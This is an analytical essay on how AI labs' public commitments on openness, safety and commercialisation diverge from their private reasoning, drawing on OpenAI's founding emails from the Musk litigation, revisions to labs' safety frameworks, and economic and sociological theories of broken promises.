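# When an AI lab's public commitments and its private reasoning diverge

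## What counts as a gap between a lab's promises and its reasons

The founders of OpenAI, the company that later built ChatGPT, said in their launch statement that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" (OpenAI, 2015). Three weeks later, in January 2016, research director Ilya Sutskever told co-chair Elon Musk by email that it would make sense to "start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) released the email in response to a lawsuit by Musk.

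AI labs, the companies and nonprofits that build the most capable AI models, make many public promises. They decide what to do about those promises in emails, memos and meetings that outsiders rarely see. Sometimes their private reasoning doesn't match their promises. It is often hard to tell whether this has happened in a given case, partly because people accuse labs of breaking promises in several quite different situations.

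A public commitment is a statement by which a lab tells outsiders what it will or will not do, whether or not it is legally binding. Commitments can vary widely in strength, even within one sentence. In that 2015 statement, OpenAI's founders wrote only that researchers would be encouraged to publish, but that the company's patents, "if any", would be shared with the world. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compares successive versions of labs' safety policies, counts commitments at every strength from "must" down to "may". That seems right, since a lab can weaken a promise a lot by changing a verb. One lab changed its policy from saying that a safety case (a written argument that a model is safe enough) "will be updated" to saying that it "may be updated if deemed necessary".

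Private reasoning means the reasons decision-makers give one another, or record for themselves, for making, keeping or dropping a commitment. People also write to persuade their colleagues, so an email may not give the writer's real reasons. People in the same lab can also have different reasons. In notes from November 2017, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), co-founder Greg Brockman describes Sutskever as leaning towards a for-profit company but able to accept a nonprofit, and Sam Altman, now the chief executive, as mostly wanting the other two to be motivated.

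Drift is a widening gap between a public commitment and the private reasoning or conduct behind it. Showing drift requires evidence from at least two dates, so the 2016 email on its own shows only that a gap existed very early.

Most of the disputes concern openness, safety or commercialisation. Openness is about whether a lab publishes its research, code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can use to run it). Safety is about which tests a lab runs on a model and what it does if the results are bad. Commercialisation is about who profits from the technology and who controls the company. Much of the argument about commercialisation has been about OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and now has a nonprofit controlling a for-profit public benefit corporation.

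### Why labs make promises

Promises are usually written for an audience, which helps explain what they say. OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that they hoped their goal and structure would be "what matters most to the best in the field", a line aimed at recruits. In the same statement, they said funders had committed $1 billion. OpenAI later wrote that Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not give. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else.

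In 2023, the White House began collecting voluntary commitments from AI companies, whose audience was customers and regulators. Sixteen companies had signed by mid-2024. They promised to make sure products were safe before release and to earn public trust, and said they intended to keep these commitments until regulation on the same issues took effect.

A lab's reasons for a promise can also involve its rivals. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced the third version of its safety policy, it said it had hoped the first version would start a "race to the top" among competitors and later inform laws (Anthropic, 2026). It had also wanted to bind its own staff by making safeguards a requirement for launching new models. Anthropic says the plan partly worked, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months.

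The promise can still be sincere, since a lab can want good recruits and also believe in publishing. But the audience affects how long the promise is likely to last. Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", according to the fuller text of the 2016 email on Internal Tech Emails, an online archive of technology executives' correspondence. A promise made for that reason holds for as long as the lab needs recruits and the recruits care about sharing.

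### Safety frameworks

Labs put most of their detailed safety promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they will test for and limit severe risks from their most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September, called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

Under an if-then policy, the lab names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it and tests its models against that threshold. If a model reaches it, the lab must have certain safeguards in place. Stricter versions require the lab to stop training or deployment until it does. For example, one threshold in earlier versions of Anthropic's policy was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Reaching it required AI Safety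 Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which protect against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic activated these safeguards in May 2025 without proof that a model had reached the threshold, because it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that had done so. The best known are:

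- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework
- Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which Meta renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026
- Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework

The others belong to Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six more companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, that had agreed to the same commitments but had not yet published a framework when METR wrote the index.

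These documents differ a lot in what they promise. In METR's December 2025 comparison, nine of the twelve had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Anthropic's had both, but two months later the company dropped its commitment to pause if the required safeguards were not ready.

These commitments are also becoming less voluntary. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a framework and "comply with" it, though each developer still writes its own and can revise it.

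### Reasons and conduct

A gap between words and reasons is a different thing from a gap between words and conduct. Either can exist without the other.

A lab can keep a promise for reasons it does not state. For example, OpenAI published its research partly to recruit, and anyone who checked only whether the papers came out would have found nothing wrong.

A lab can also break a promise it made sincerely. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that well-intentioned companies may struggle to comply with measures that need others to act as well. Protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers seems to be such a measure. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that calls this level of security "currently not possible", so a lab could promise it sincerely and still fail to achieve it.

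A lab's conduct is hard to see from outside. Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments on what they had disclosed, and eleven got zero for the security of model weights. A zero can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work but published no evidence. The score doesn't measure whether the company meant to keep the commitments it signed.

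For someone relying on a lab's promise today, conduct is mostly what matters, but the lab's reasons help predict what it will do when the promise becomes hard to keep. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's 2026 policy, gives his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expects a company that made a safety commitment only to look good to abandon it at the point "where it would clearly bite". Until then, the company could behave exactly as a sincere one would.

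### Four kinds of gap

Some promises are insincere when the lab makes them. Section 1572 of the California Civil Code includes among acts of fraud "a promise made without any intention of performing it". The section covers contracts, so it would not apply to most blog posts, but intention at the time of the promise is the right test here too. In one alleged case, Musk's lawyers said Brockman had hidden plans for a for-profit company from Musk, and quoted Brockman's 2017 notes, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp being a for-profit with a public purpose). OpenAI answers that the note was about a commitment Musk was demanding, and that Brockman and Sutskever decided not to give it.

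The longer passage supports OpenAI on that point, since just before those words Brockman writes that he doesn't want to say they are committed. But he also concedes there that Musk could "correctly" say "we weren't honest with him in the end", and the passage itself has an omission, marked with dots. To prove insincerity, one would need a complete record, from the day of the promise or earlier, in which the people making it plan not to keep it. A breach years later does not prove it. The trial did not settle the question either, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

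A sincere promise can also stay in force after the reasons for it have gone. By OpenAI's account, its founders realised in early 2017 that their work would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise, and for some time afterwards the company remained a nonprofit in public while they discussed alternatives in private. OpenAI denies ever promising to stay a nonprofit. Comparing public documents will not reveal this kind of gap, because the public text has not changed. Finding it requires private records from two dates, one giving the original reason and a later one showing that the people in charge had stopped believing it. The later record can look like evidence that the promise was never sincere, so its date is needed to tell the two cases apart.

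Outsiders sometimes read a promise as stronger than its text. Karnofsky says this happened with Anthropic's pause commitment. Many people took it as the company "binding ourselves to the mast", he writes, although the policy always had an escape clause that let Anthropic loosen the commitment if other developers were not keeping to similar ones. He adds that Anthropic is responsible for the impression.

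Outsiders had grounds for the stronger reading, though. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, also describes the first version as a commitment to pause. Judging a case like this requires comparing the full dated text, including its escape clauses, with what the lab's staff were telling outsiders in the same period. It also helps to know whether anyone at the lab tried to correct the stronger reading. A drafter's later recollection is weaker evidence than any of these.

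Finally, a lab can make an open revision, which means changing a commitment and telling the public what changed and why. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it announced that it was giving up the pause commitment and explained its reasons at length. A revision is silent if the lab changes a published commitment without identifying the change in its own account of the revision.

A single document can contain both announced and unannounced changes. When OpenAI issued the second version of its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it listed twelve changes, including one that allowed it to adjust safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without them. The list omitted a new footnote under which models derived from one below the "High" risk threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Zhu, who traced both changes, notes that the omission does not imply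 a motive.

A reader needs only the two versions of a commitment and the lab's own account of the changes to tell whether the lab revised it openly or silently. Only private records provide evidence about whether the lab made the changes for the reasons it gave.

One promise can pass through several of these. If Karnofsky is right, outsiders read the pause commitment as firmer than it was, and it stayed in force for about a year while he pushed inside the company to change it, before Anthropic publicly revised it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many close observers call it a broken commitment. They and Karnofsky may agree on nearly all the facts but disagree about what the original text promised.

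### What each kind of evidence can observe

Much of the available evidence covers only text. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found some form of the word "ethics" in 16 of them, while "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. These counts are solid evidence about vocabulary, but they don't show why OpenAI's writers prefer one word to the other or what its engineers did that year.

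Theory makes no observations of its own, though it can predict where gaps should appear. The other kinds of evidence compare as follows.

| Evidence | Text | Conduct | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court records | Yes | In part | Yes, as people wrote them at the time, in excerpts the parties chose |
| Insider accounts | Rarely | Yes, from one vantage point | Yes, as remembered or leaked |
| Public revisions | Yes | Little | Only the reasons the lab gives in public |
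| Coding studies | Yes | Only what labs disclose | No |
| Lobbying records | Positions put to lawmakers | Yes, towards lawmakers | By inference |
| Experiments and surveys | No | No | No; they measure how audiences react |
| History of commitment devices (arrangements that make breaking a promise costly or impossible) | The terms | Whether the promise held | Little |
| Audits | Yes | Yes, within the agreed access | Only if auditors can read internal discussions |

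## Theory: why promises and reasons come apart

Long before AI labs existed, economists and sociologists studied why governments, schools and companies say one thing and do another. Their explanations differ mainly in how large a role intent plays. In some, a decision-maker weighs a promise and abandons it, while in others actions diverge from promises without anyone deciding that they should.

### Promises that stop being worth keeping

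Time inconsistency means that a promise worth making today may not be worth keeping when it falls due. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. But once the houses are built, the government's best option is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams and levees.

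Patents have the same problem. A government promises inventors a monopoly so that they will invent things. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to cancel the patent and let everyone copy it. A government that always did what was best at that moment would cancel every patent, and people would have much less reason to invent.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if it is the best choice in each period, given what people have already done and given that the government will choose in the same way later. They showed that a consistent policy is usually worse than the best plan the government could have made at the start. With two periods, the difference comes down to one term. Let S be the welfare of society, π₂ the policy in the second period, and x₁ and x₂ what people do in the first and second periods. By the second period x₁ has already happened, so the policymaker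 ignores any effect of π₂ on it. Someone planning from the start would also count:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The consistent policy is the best one only if people's early behaviour doesn't respond to the policy they expect later, or if that behaviour makes no difference overall, counting both its direct effects and its effects through what people do next.

For an AI lab, x₁ could be a decision that the lab's promise helps bring about, such as a researcher's decision to join or a legislator's decision to hold off on regulation. By the time the promise falls due, the researcher has already joined and the legislator has already waited, so a lab that reconsiders sees mostly the disadvantages of keeping it. Sutskever's 2016 email, which tied openness to recruitment, came close to this reasoning.

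None of this requires bad people, short-sightedness or a conflict of interest. Kydland and Prescott wrote that the reason to deny policymakers discretion is "not that they are stupid or evil", and their policymaker takes the whole future into account. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that they found the problem even in a society of identical households.

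So we should expect labs to drift from a promise when outsiders have already acted on it and keeping it has become a burden. People who understand a lab's incentives should doubt the promise from the start, just as nobody is fooled in the flood-plain story. If recruits or regulators feel betrayed by a lab, either they misjudged its incentives or those incentives changed in a way they could not foresee.

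### Promises as cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, it binds nobody and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such statements can still carry some information if the speaker and the listener want similar enough things. In their model, the speaker knows a number and the listener acts on what the speaker says about it. The speaker reveals only the range in which the number lies, and the listener can learn more when the two sides' interests are closer.

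Suppose every lab has a true level of commitment to safety between 0 and 100, with all levels equally likely. Each lab wants outsiders to think it is 10 points more committed than it is, but not much more, because outsiders would then expect things it is unwilling to do.

Outsiders can't rely on exact claims. If they believed them, every lab would add 10 points, outsiders would learn to subtract 10, and labs would start adding 20. But two vague claims can be informative. Labs below 30 say "low" and labs above 30 say "high". Outsiders who hear "low" assume 15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "high" assume 65. A lab at 30 wants people to believe 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65, so it has no preference. A lab at 20 wants people to believe 30, so it prefers "low". If labs wanted to seem 25 points more committed than they are, all of them would say "high" and outsiders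 would learn nothing from the word.

This could be why labs' promises are often vague, although lawyers' caution would have the same effect. People are somewhat more honest than the model assumes. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) confirmed in laboratory experiments that less information gets through when interests diverge, but speakers consistently revealed more than the theory predicts.

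A speaker who makes a promise can still change course later. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, suggest that listeners ask whether the speaker would want people to believe the promise only if it were true, and whether the speaker would have a reason to keep it if people did believe it.

These tests are useful for promises labs make to each other, such as a promise to be careful if others are. Farrell and Rabin discuss a game with two hunters. If both hunt stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, she gets nothing and the other gets 8. A hunter who promises to hunt stag and expects to be believed has a good reason to keep her promise, so it passes the second test. It fails the first, because she would want the other to hunt stag even if she secretly planned to hunt rabbits. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise is not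 credible. Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talking would still help a good deal.

If each lab prefers to be careful as long as the others are, the labs are in roughly the hunters' position, and Anthropic's hope of starting a "race to the top" makes some sense. But a promise to hold back fails both tests if each lab prefers to race whatever the others do. People disagree about whether voluntary promises can slow a race partly because they disagree about which of these games the labs are playing.

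*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which listeners can verify information, so speakers can withhold it but cannot lie. Safety frameworks have features of both. Anyone can check what a framework promises, and someone with enough access could check much of what the lab does. A lab's stated reason for making a promise is much closer to cheap talk.

### Decoupling and organised hypocrisy

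The economists' models treat an organisation as a single decision-maker, while sociologists have looked at what happens inside it. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, programmes and policies because society expects a proper organisation to have them. These bring legitimacy and money whether or not they improve the work.

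General rules often fit particular cases badly. A curriculum required by the government may not suit a school's students. A school that enforced such rules strictly would teach worse, and one that inspected itself closely would only create a public record of its own inconsistencies. According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations deal with this by decoupling, or separating the policies they display from their actual work. They make goals vague, leave the details to professionals and avoid collecting awkward data. Hospitals, for example, count the patients they treat and try to ignore information on cure rates. Organisations also minimise inspection, and outsiders often accept this because everyone finds it easier to assume good faith.

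Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence decoupling creates is "in no way fraudulent", because staff who believe in the official structure also work informally to make things go well. The staff of a decoupled lab could therefore be sincere.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling to be strongest where results are hard to judge, such as in schools, research and development units, and government bureaucracies. Car makers have less room for it because customers can inspect each car. An AI lab seems to be in both positions. Customers can quickly check whether its model writes working code, but it is very hard for anyone to tell whether the lab has done enough to prevent a rare catastrophe. If Meyer and Rowan are right, a lab's safety policies should be more loosely connected to its work than its product plans are.

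They also predicted that organisations in one industry would have similar formal structures but quite different practices. The similar safety frameworks that labs adopted after 2023 fit the first part of that prediction, but they fit Anthropic's explanation that rivals copied a good idea equally well. Choosing between the two explanations would require comparing what the labs do under their similar policies.

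In *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, Brunsson (1986) studied Swedish local governments, which have to satisfy groups that want incompatible things. Before an election, the leading politicians of one city ranked 44 possible investments, put a new school at the top, and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked the school next to last. A month later, the budget left it out and included four other projects. The city eventually built one of the four, a new town hall.

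Brunsson argues that an organisation has three outputs: talk, decisions and products. It can use each to satisfy a different group. This became known as organised hypocrisy after Brunsson developed the idea at book length in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989). No individual has to be a hypocrite, because different people or departments often do the talking, the deciding and the producing.

Talk can also compensate for action. Brunsson noted that a liberal government, not a socialist one, carried out the most extensive nationalisation of Swedish industry. He suggested that an organisation can act in one direction more easily if its stated beliefs point in the other.

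AI labs have to satisfy investors who want products, staff who joined because of safety, and governments that want both growth and caution. On Brunsson's account, a lab might talk most about safety just when it is releasing models fastest. This is a stronger claim than decoupling, because outsiders can learn little about what a lab does from a policy that is merely decoupled from its work, but they could be misled by talk that compensates for action.

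The claim is also hard to test. Anyone who already distrusts a lab can treat each new safety promise as further evidence of hypocrisy. A fair test would need dated records of what the lab said and did, to see whether it talked more about safety when its conduct got worse.

### Structural secrecy

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had warned that cold could damage the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints, and advised against launching below 53°F. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and that it was 36°F at liftoff.

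The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the decision to launch Challenger was a mistake and involved no misconduct, although it looks like a calculated gamble. Part of her explanation is the "normalization of deviance". Over the years, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises it, NASA came to treat abnormal O-ring behaviour as normal. The other part is structural secrecy, in which the division of labour and the layers of hierarchy kept anyone from assembling the whole picture. Psych Safety's summary of the book says that knowledge that looks damning in hindsight was "dispersed and locally reasonable at the time".

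Structural secrecy can't fully explain the final decision, because the managers heard a warning before the launch from the people who knew most about the O-rings. It seems better at explaining why years of earlier decisions had made that warning look weaker than it was.

A similar pattern preceded the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. As Vaughan describes in *NASA Revisited*, engineers asked for satellite images of the shuttle in orbit to check for damage from falling foam, and NASA managers refused. The investigation board also found an organisational failure, but Vaughan largely wrote its chapter on the history behind the accident, so the finding is weaker support for her theory than it appears.

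The same thing could happen at a lab. One team might rewrite a risk threshold, another might move the security commitments to a different document, and someone else might write the announcement. They could all do their jobs reasonably without anyone noticing that a promise had disappeared.

Zhu points out that structural secrecy and decoupling predict different patterns when a lab revises its policies. If structural secrecy is the cause, the lab should omit favourable changes from its account as often as unfavourable ones. If the lab is protecting its public image, as in decoupling or organised hypocrisy, it should hide unfavourable changes more often. In Zhu's data, labs disclosed weakened commitments less often than strengthened ones, which fits the second pattern better.

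Even so, Zhu notes that the people who write these accounts may simply prefer what they have added. This makes the two theories harder to tell apart than their predictions suggest.

### Keeping, revising or drifting

The following model is invented for explanation, and its numbers don't describe any real lab.

A lab has made a promise and would gain G by leaving it. It has three options:

- It can keep the promise, which gives it 0.
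- It can revise the promise openly. This costs r in criticism and lost trust, so the lab ends up with G − r.
- It can drift silently. If outsiders detect this, which happens with probability p, it costs R. On average the lab ends up with G − pR.

Let G be 100 and R be 200. The table shows what happens when r and p change.

| Cost of open revision (r) | Chance of detection (p) | Keep | Revise openly | Drift silently | Best for the lab |
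|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.3 | 0 | 20 | 40 | Drift silently |
| 80 | 0.6 | 0 | 20 | −20 | Revise openly |
| 120 | 0.3 | 0 | −20 | 40 | Drift silently |
| 120 | 0.6 | 0 | −20 | −20 | Keep |

In the first two rows, better detection leads the lab to revise its promise openly rather than drift from it in secret, but not to keep it. Even if outsiders were certain to catch every silent change, the lab would still gain 20 by announcing that it was abandoning the promise. Outsiders would at least know that it had done so.

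In the last two rows, critics punish open revision more heavily. The lab now keeps its promise when detection is good, but it still drifts silently when detection is poor.

The heavier penalty can also make things worse. Suppose p is 0.45, so that silent drift is worth 10. If the penalty for open revision is 80, open revision is worth 20 and the lab prefers it. If the penalty is 120, open revision is worth −20 and the lab switches to silent drift. In general, the lab prefers silence to openness whenever pR is less than r. So people who criticise labs harshly for announcing a retreat, without getting any better at spotting unannounced ones, encourage labs to hide their retreats.

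The lab will keep its promise only if, whichever of the two ways out it took, it would lose at least as much as it gained. Only the last of the four cases in the table meets this condition.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a single decision-maker who compares payoffs. Vaughan spent much of her career arguing against this view, which she calls the "amoral calculator". *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed evidence that anyone had carefully weighed costs and benefits. Vaughan adds that employees can break a rule together without knowing it, when each takes one legitimate step. The threat of a penalty can't deter employees who break a lab's promise in this way, because they don't know they are breaking it.

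The evidence is mixed, though. Vaughan also describes documents in which Ford executives weighed the cost of redesigning the Pinto, which had already killed people in accidents, against the cost of further deaths. And some surveys that gave managers hypothetical cases found that penalties were a deterrent in some situations. The model probably fits a formal decision to rewrite a policy better than it fits slow drift across several departments.

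It also assumes that the lab knows how much changing a commitment would hurt it, but a lab can only guess how likely outsiders are to notice a change and how angry they will be. An open revision may do very little or a great deal of harm to the lab, depending on whether the public finds the reasons convincing.

The most serious omission is that nobody in the model changes their mind about what is right. G could be the money from releasing an AI system early, or the good that a lab expects to do by dropping a rule it now believes is harmful. The model treats both as temptations to break a promise.

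### The case for flexible promises

It can be right to abandon a promise, and the case for allowing this is strong when the promise was made with little knowledge of the future. The first safety frameworks set rules for AI models that nobody had built yet, using tests untried on such models, so some of the rules were bound to be wrong. A lab that kept to them could spend its effort on a minor danger while a worse one appeared elsewhere. Its restraint might also do little good if less careful rivals carried on.

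Rigid rules can create the gap between public commitments and private reasoning that they are meant to prevent. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations decouple their practice from their formal rules because general rules fit particular cases badly. A lab that cannot change a bad rule has a strong reason to keep it on paper and work around it. Being able to change the rule would leave the lab with less to hide. Rigidity also discourages promises, because if the public will hold a lab to every word for ever, the lab is safest promising very little or promising vaguely. A flexible promise may therefore be more honest and more ambitious than a rigid one.

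Kydland and Prescott note that a rule can depend on things people will observe later, so a lab could promise different actions for different test results. But this only works for possibilities the lab can foresee when it writes the rule. Where understanding is poor, Kydland and Prescott preferred simple, steady policies such as constant tax rates. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a technology that changes every few months.

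Flexibility requires someone to decide when circumstances have changed enough to justify revising a commitment. If the lab decides, it judges its own case when it has the most to gain from a particular answer. A lab that has given in to temptation can publish, and may believe, the same explanation as a lab that has learned something.

Kydland and Prescott proposed rules that could be changed, but only slowly. They wanted the rules to be simple enough that any departure would be obvious, and suggested that changes to tax and monetary rules might take effect only after two years, with room for faster action in emergencies. A similar delay would let a lab correct a mistaken promise, but would prevent it from dropping a promise as soon as keeping it began to hurt the lab. Two years is probably too long for AI, given how fast the models change. A shorter delay would help less, and an emergency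 exception would bring back the question of who decides what counts as an emergency.

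## Court records: OpenAI on openness and nonprofit status

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million, left its board in February 2018 and sued it in 2024. He accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of turning a charity into a business after assuring him that they would not. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk, who by then owned a rival lab, xAI, had once wanted a for-profit under his control. During the dispute, the two sides released emails, text messages and private notes from 2015 to 2018 that show in unusual detail what the founders told each other while they were making public promises.

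### Openness before the launch

The founders planned limits on openness before they announced the company. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released correspondence, Altman suggested to Musk in June 2015 that they hold "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied, "Agree on all". That November, Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

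OpenAI said less about limits in public. Its December 2015 launch statement encouraged researchers to publish and described no process for withholding work, though one word may have hinted at limits. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted on launch day for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reproduces the statement with the founders' wish that AI be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely". Either someone edited the page later or two versions circulated at the time. An accident seems more likely than a deliberate change, because removing the word makes the founding promise sound more open, and it would be odd for a company accused of becoming less open to want that.

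The certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed in Delaware the same month was looser than the launch statement. It committed the company only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", as OpenAI (2025) recalled in a court motion. Higginbotham (2015), however, reported in the Fortune article *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* that the company would make any advances public.

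Part of the gap between OpenAI's promise and its practice therefore began with a journalist's summary, but the founders probably encouraged the stronger reading. Three weeks after the launch, someone wrote to Musk to complain that Musk, Altman and others had been giving many interviews "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI".

In a November 2015 email, Brockman told Musk that the launch post mostly had to appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. Musk wanted the general public to root for them too, but on 8 December he wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Ilya Sutskever repeated their reasoning in January, when he wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment. Three people giving the same reason within six weeks is much better evidence of a motive than a single clause in one email.

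In the same November email, Brockman gave a motive besides recruitment. He said he hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards humanity winning, rather than any one company. He immediately added that this was the best way to build a leading research institution. He doesn't seem to have seen any conflict between these aims, and there may not have been one yet.

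### The January 2016 email and the Wired answer

The person who complained about the interviews also argued that open-sourcing AI might make the world less safe, and sent Musk a link to an essay on the subject. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He summarised the essay's argument about a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in an AI's abilities. If a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, he wrote, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever seems to have accepted this, because he went on to say that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He put the remark about recruitment in brackets at the end, and Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

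Sutskever gave a safety reason for becoming less open later and a recruitment reason for sharing in the meantime. The safety reason is respectable, and critics of OpenAI were making the same argument in public. The recruitment reason is harder to reconcile with the launch statement, which had presented publishing as part of building value "for everyone rather than shareholders".

OpenAI quoted the email in the main text of its March 2024 post but stopped just before the words about recruitment, with a footnote pointing to the email itself. It used the quote to show Musk understood that the mission did not require giving away artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. The email supports this as far as Musk's one-word reply can, but it is not evidence of what recruits, other donors or the public understood.

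Eleven weeks later, a fact-checker at Wired asked Brockman whether it would be accurate to say that OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman sent Musk his proposed answer. He wrote that giving away the research seemed best for the time being, but that in the longer term "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would still give away all the benefits of its research. Musk replied "Sounds good".

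This draft disclosed much of the private view, including that OpenAI might become less open and the safety reason for doing so. Brockman's readiness to tell Wired this counts against the harshest interpretation of the January email, that the founders advertised openness while keeping their plan to end it secret. But the draft left out recruitment and was softer than the email. Sutskever had written that being less open "will make sense", while Brockman wrote only that sharing "might not" be best. The exchange shows what Brockman meant to tell the fact-checker, but not what Wired printed.

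### Other reasons for closing

Two years later, in January 2018, Andrej Karpathy gave Musk new reasons for OpenAI to be less open. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left for Musk's car company, Tesla, sent him a chart of papers submitted to a leading AI conference, which showed 83 from Google. He argued that OpenAI could not compete with Google on money, and that if it kept doing research in the open it might be helping Google "for free". Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman and called it "exactly right".

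Brockman had already responded to the chart by telling Musk, "We don't encourage paper writing", so OpenAI did not try to maximise its number of accepted papers. This plainly contradicts the launch statement, which had promised strong encouragement to publish "whether as papers, blog posts, or code". But Brockman was defending a small lab against an unflattering comparison and had a reason to play down papers, and OpenAI could still have been encouraging blog posts and code. In the same email, he wrote that he wanted OpenAI to keep other labs "honest and open via leading by example".

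In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit arm. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers recounts in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026, FindLaw text) that Microsoft also got an exclusive licence to commercialise one OpenAI model for a year, during which the model could not be open source. In April 2020 OpenAI amended its 2015 certificate of incorporation so that the company would seek to "distribute" its technology for the public benefit, rather than "open source" it.

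Neither Sutskever in his email nor Brockman in his draft for Wired had mentioned a commercial reason for withholding work. OpenAI may have remained sincere about the safety reason, but by 2019 it would have had to keep that model closed even if its researchers had thought it harmless. This is drift, and a reader comparing the 2015 and 2020 certificates would see the change in wording but not the licence.

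Musk complained publicly in September 2020 that Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, seemed "like the opposite of open". He had less reason to be surprised than the public did, because he had agreed in 2016 that OpenAI would become less open. But the argument he had agreed with was about safety, not about giving Microsoft an exclusive licence.

### Nonprofit status in 2017

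Three weeks before OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote that it would "probably" be better to have an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. The others preferred a nonprofit, and they announced OpenAI as one.

By July 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever were reconsidering the nonprofit structure. Brockman told Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any more, and that Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman sent Musk a plan to keep the research nonprofit until the end of 2017 and start a for-profit in 2018.

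An undated mission page on OpenAI's website describes "a non-profit research company" whose 60 staff work towards the mission "regardless of the opportunities for selfish gain". Sutskever had counted 55 staff that July, so the page probably dates from the months when the founders were negotiating over shares in a for-profit.

Those negotiations were partly about money. In September Brockman asked himself in his notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The line is embarrassing next to the mission page, though he was weighing an offer at the time. He also partly disclosed this motive on 20 September, when he and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that they had let the idea of financial return drive their decisions, and that this was wrong.

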